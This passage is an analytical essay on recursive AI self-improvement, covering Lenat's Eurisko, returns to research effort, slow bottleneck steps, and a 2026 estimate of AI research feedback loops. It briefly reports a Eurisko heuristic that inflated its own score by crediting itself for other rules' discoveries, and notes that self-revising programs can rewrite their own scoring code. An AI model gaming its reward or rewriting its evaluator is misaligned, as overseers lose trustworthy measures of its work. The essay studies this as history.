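Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, built at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, was an early practical test of that premise. Its predecessor, AM, explored elementary mathematics using 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown argue that AM was limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Eurisko treated heuristics as another subject to explore, so its heuristics could revise each other.

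In *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), Lenat describes how Eurisko used one of its rules, which suggested generalising anything that had often succeeded, to change a heuristic called H12. It replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version passed a quick first test of relevance much more often, but passed the full test no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that it kept permanently forbids replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

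Eurisko became famous for winning a national tournament of the wargame Traveller in 1981, and again in 1982 under changed rules. Players had to design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. Most entered about 20 large ships with one huge gun each, while Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small missiles. Lenat says it had found loopholes in the rules but little that would apply to real ships. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

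Lenat steered the program heavily. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the victory and Eurisko with 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. He told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played the game before the tournament, so he was not passing on an expert player's tactics.

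Lenat also applied Eurisko to circuit design. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reports that three experiments on three-dimensional devices produced some novel designs and design rules. Eurisko first worked with charges moving through silicon and quickly rediscovered the standard transistor and the diode. Lenat attributed this to their short descriptions in the language his team had given it. Gibbons, the team's expert on devices, then had them move to a higher level of description. At that level, Eurisko found a device that computes two logical functions at once with only seven small regions of material. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets, which had taken 1,300 hours.

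Eurisko could become a better designer only by improving its heuristics or its own code, and it made less progress on these than on fleets and circuits. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful rule specific to mathematics. Eurisko occasionally sped up its own code by substituting a faster test of equality, but most such substitutions were useless or introduced bugs. Its attempts to change the code that controlled its search always introduced bugs.

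One new heuristic earned nearly the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to move part of the program into protected code that the heuristics could not change. Scoring for chip layouts and neural networks has similar weaknesses, but a program that revises itself can also rewrite the code that scores it.

Lenat attributes the difficulty to the search space. AM defined each mathematical concept by a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, useful changes became rare. Heuristics were harder to change usefully from the start, because some contained more than a page of code. Lenat split them into many small labelled parts, which reduced the average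 piece from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko's changes began to succeed again. But about every seven new heuristics required a new kind of part. Each advance thus made the program's language less suitable for the next, and people had done most of the repairs. Haase, who worked on a successor at MIT, observes in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

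Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson drew different lessons from Eurisko in a debate on their shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky treated it as a real case of self-improvement that stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. He compared the threshold for sustained self-improvement to that of a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies down if each fission causes slightly less than one more on average and keeps growing if it causes slightly more. A program with a deeper understanding of its own design might therefore cross the threshold suddenly. Hanson agreed with Lenat, who had concluded that Eurisko learned slowly because it knew so little, and who went on to build Cyc, a hand-written store of common knowledge. If ability depends on accumulating a lot of knowledge, many organisations will contribute to it and share it, so one system is unlikely to get far ahead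 of the rest.

Eurisko can't settle this question because it is a single program, known mostly from Lenat's own account, and nobody can tell how fast it would have improved without his daily selection. Even if Lenat and Hanson were right about why it stalled, language models need not stall for the same reason, since they have much of the knowledge it lacked.

### Returns to research effort

Economists express Good's unstated premise in terms of the returns to research effort, r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If doubling all the work ever done on a program quadruples its efficiency, r is 2.

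In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the previous one. But the previous doubling has made the software 2^r times as efficient, so the work also goes 2^r times as fast. The time for each doubling, relative to the one before, is therefore

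2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1 − r).

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is steady. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress slows. If r is 1.2, each takes 0.87 times as long, and progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes one year, the formula then gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, though physical limits would stop the process earlier.

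Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and eight colleagues published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in September 2026. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition that progress speeds up without any additional people or chips.

The best-known evidence of diminishing returns comes from the chip industry. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number has grown even though design software has made each engineer far more productive.

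That result is compatible with a feedback loop in chips. Although ideas became harder to find, density doubled about 20 times over those roughly four decades while research effort doubled about four times. That is about five doublings of density per doubling of effort, which puts r at roughly 5. Progress was still not explosive, because people did most of the research and denser chips did not increase the number of engineers in proportion. A high r therefore leads to acceleration only if the output can do the research. Transistor density is also a poor measure of how well a computer designs chips.

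Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, apply the same reasoning to AI software. They argue from the historical rate at which research has improved algorithms that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. But companies increased their computing power along with their research staff during the years the historical data cover, so it is hard to tell how much progress the same staff would have made on a fixed stock of chips.

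Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also models the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and the distance between current software and the best possible. If current software is already close to that best, even an r well above 1 produces only a short burst of progress.

### Steps that stay slow

The simplest model assumes that AI speeds up every part of the work. Suppose instead that a new generation of chips takes 36 months, of which AI can automate 12. If it does those 12 months' work s times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

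36 ÷ (24 + 12/s).

Tripling the speed of design makes the cycle 1.29 times as fast. Even instant design makes it only 1.5 times as fast, because the other 24 months remain. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on design's share of the cycle. Jalapeño took nine months from the first RTL to tape-out and another six to manufacture, so instant design would have made that project 2.5 times as fast.

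The same limit can apply within software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training method with two processes, only one of which AI improves. If each initially takes half the computing, eliminating one at most doubles the method's efficiency. They call the result a "growth spurt" because progress accelerates for a while, then stalls on the process that AI does not improve. A single component can also have little room to improve. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a processor's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making finished models run faster, and less with architectures, which take many resources to test.

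Eth and Davidson consider two slow steps in AI research. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often requires expensive experiments. They argue in the LessWrong version of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past and could keep doing so. If that is right, these steps also get faster in each round, whereas the 24 months in the chip example stay fixed.

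Architecture search offers some evidence on this reply. Sharing weights between candidates cut the computation needed for a search by a factor of thousands, but ranking networks by their performance with shared weights put many of them in the wrong order. Researchers can clearly run experiments with much less computation, but it is less clear that they can do so without losing the information they need, particularly about ideas that help only in large models.

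Whether computing power limits the loop also depends on how well additional research labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of its models took 10%. That shows companies value experiments highly, but not what they would do with far more researchers and the same number of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing from changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether experiments must grow as the models do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest getting better evidence by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

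Even excellent algorithms might be of little use without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves it at 100, while doubling T as well raises it to 400. In this model, automating research would produce good algorithms that didn't raise capability until the hardware for them was available. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that past algorithmic gains were larger at large scale, which points in this direction. But AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could look for other kinds of algorithm.

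The feedback loop might also include hardware. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. Architecture search belongs to the software loop. AlphaChip and PrefixRL contribute to chip technology, though only by improving designs for existing manufacturing processes. None of the programs described so far increases chip production, which would require factories and machines.

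### An estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available data into one test. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

The last two factors are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research corresponds to r and equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

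They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the computation used to train a model adds about 7 points, and they assume that tripling the efficiency of its algorithms does the same. This makes the third factor 6.5 on their scale, so the effect of capability on research effort has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15. Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

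The estimate of the actual effect is rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. The gain would need to have been about ninefold to reach the threshold.

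The true figure is probably lower than 9%, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because faster engineering speeds up only part of the research. METR's own survey of technical workers found reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If the first few points added almost nothing, the most recent ones may have added much more, so the latest value could be 15% or higher even though the average is lower.

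The result is also sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, from Ho and colleagues, but also list other estimates. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a yearly gain of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, and a 2026 article by Anson Ho gives tenfold. The last two estimates cover the whole process of building a model, while the others cover only the main stage of training. The table repeats the calculation for each estimate, assuming that research inputs triple every year.

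| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the conclusion reverses. This combines the highest values for progress and the engineers' speed-up, so it is unlikely to be right, but published figures do not rule it out. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would reduce the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

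With the central figures, the strength of the loop is (ln 4 ÷ 16) × 6.5, or about 0.56, so each gain leads to another just over half as large in the next round. If, for illustration, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time counts as a permanent 1% increase in training compute, the first round of feedback would add another 0.56% and the next 0.32%. Further gains would keep shrinking toward zero, bringing the total to about 2.3%, more than double the original improvement.

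Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers in 50% of cases, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64%. These figures come from the developer, and choosing the next step is only one part of research, but older search programs left that part almost entirely to people.

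Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. Together with the survey, this suggests that engineers can feel four times as productive while the company advances much less than twice as fast. It does not show whether the loop is above or below the threshold, because a company could work at double speed indefinitely without accelerating further, and self-sustaining acceleration could begin before the pace had doubled.

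### Parameters the earlier searches inform

The older searches are most useful for estimating how long the slow steps take, because evaluating a layout and manufacturing a chip take just as long whatever program produced the design. A local gain may also have little effect on the whole system. For example, AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster, but this shortened training by only 1%.

They also provide some evidence of diminishing returns, but only within a fixed search space. In the TuNAS experiments, for example, drawing five times as many random networks added very little accuracy. Researchers can get past such a plateau by defining a better space, and r has to include the work this takes. Search records include GPU-days but not the years people spent finding good building blocks.

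How capability affects research effort is still an almost entirely open question. Zoph and Le's networks could not take over the design work, and Eurisko revised its own methods only with Lenat choosing among the revisions. AI companies could measure the effect directly by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams while the others keep the old one.
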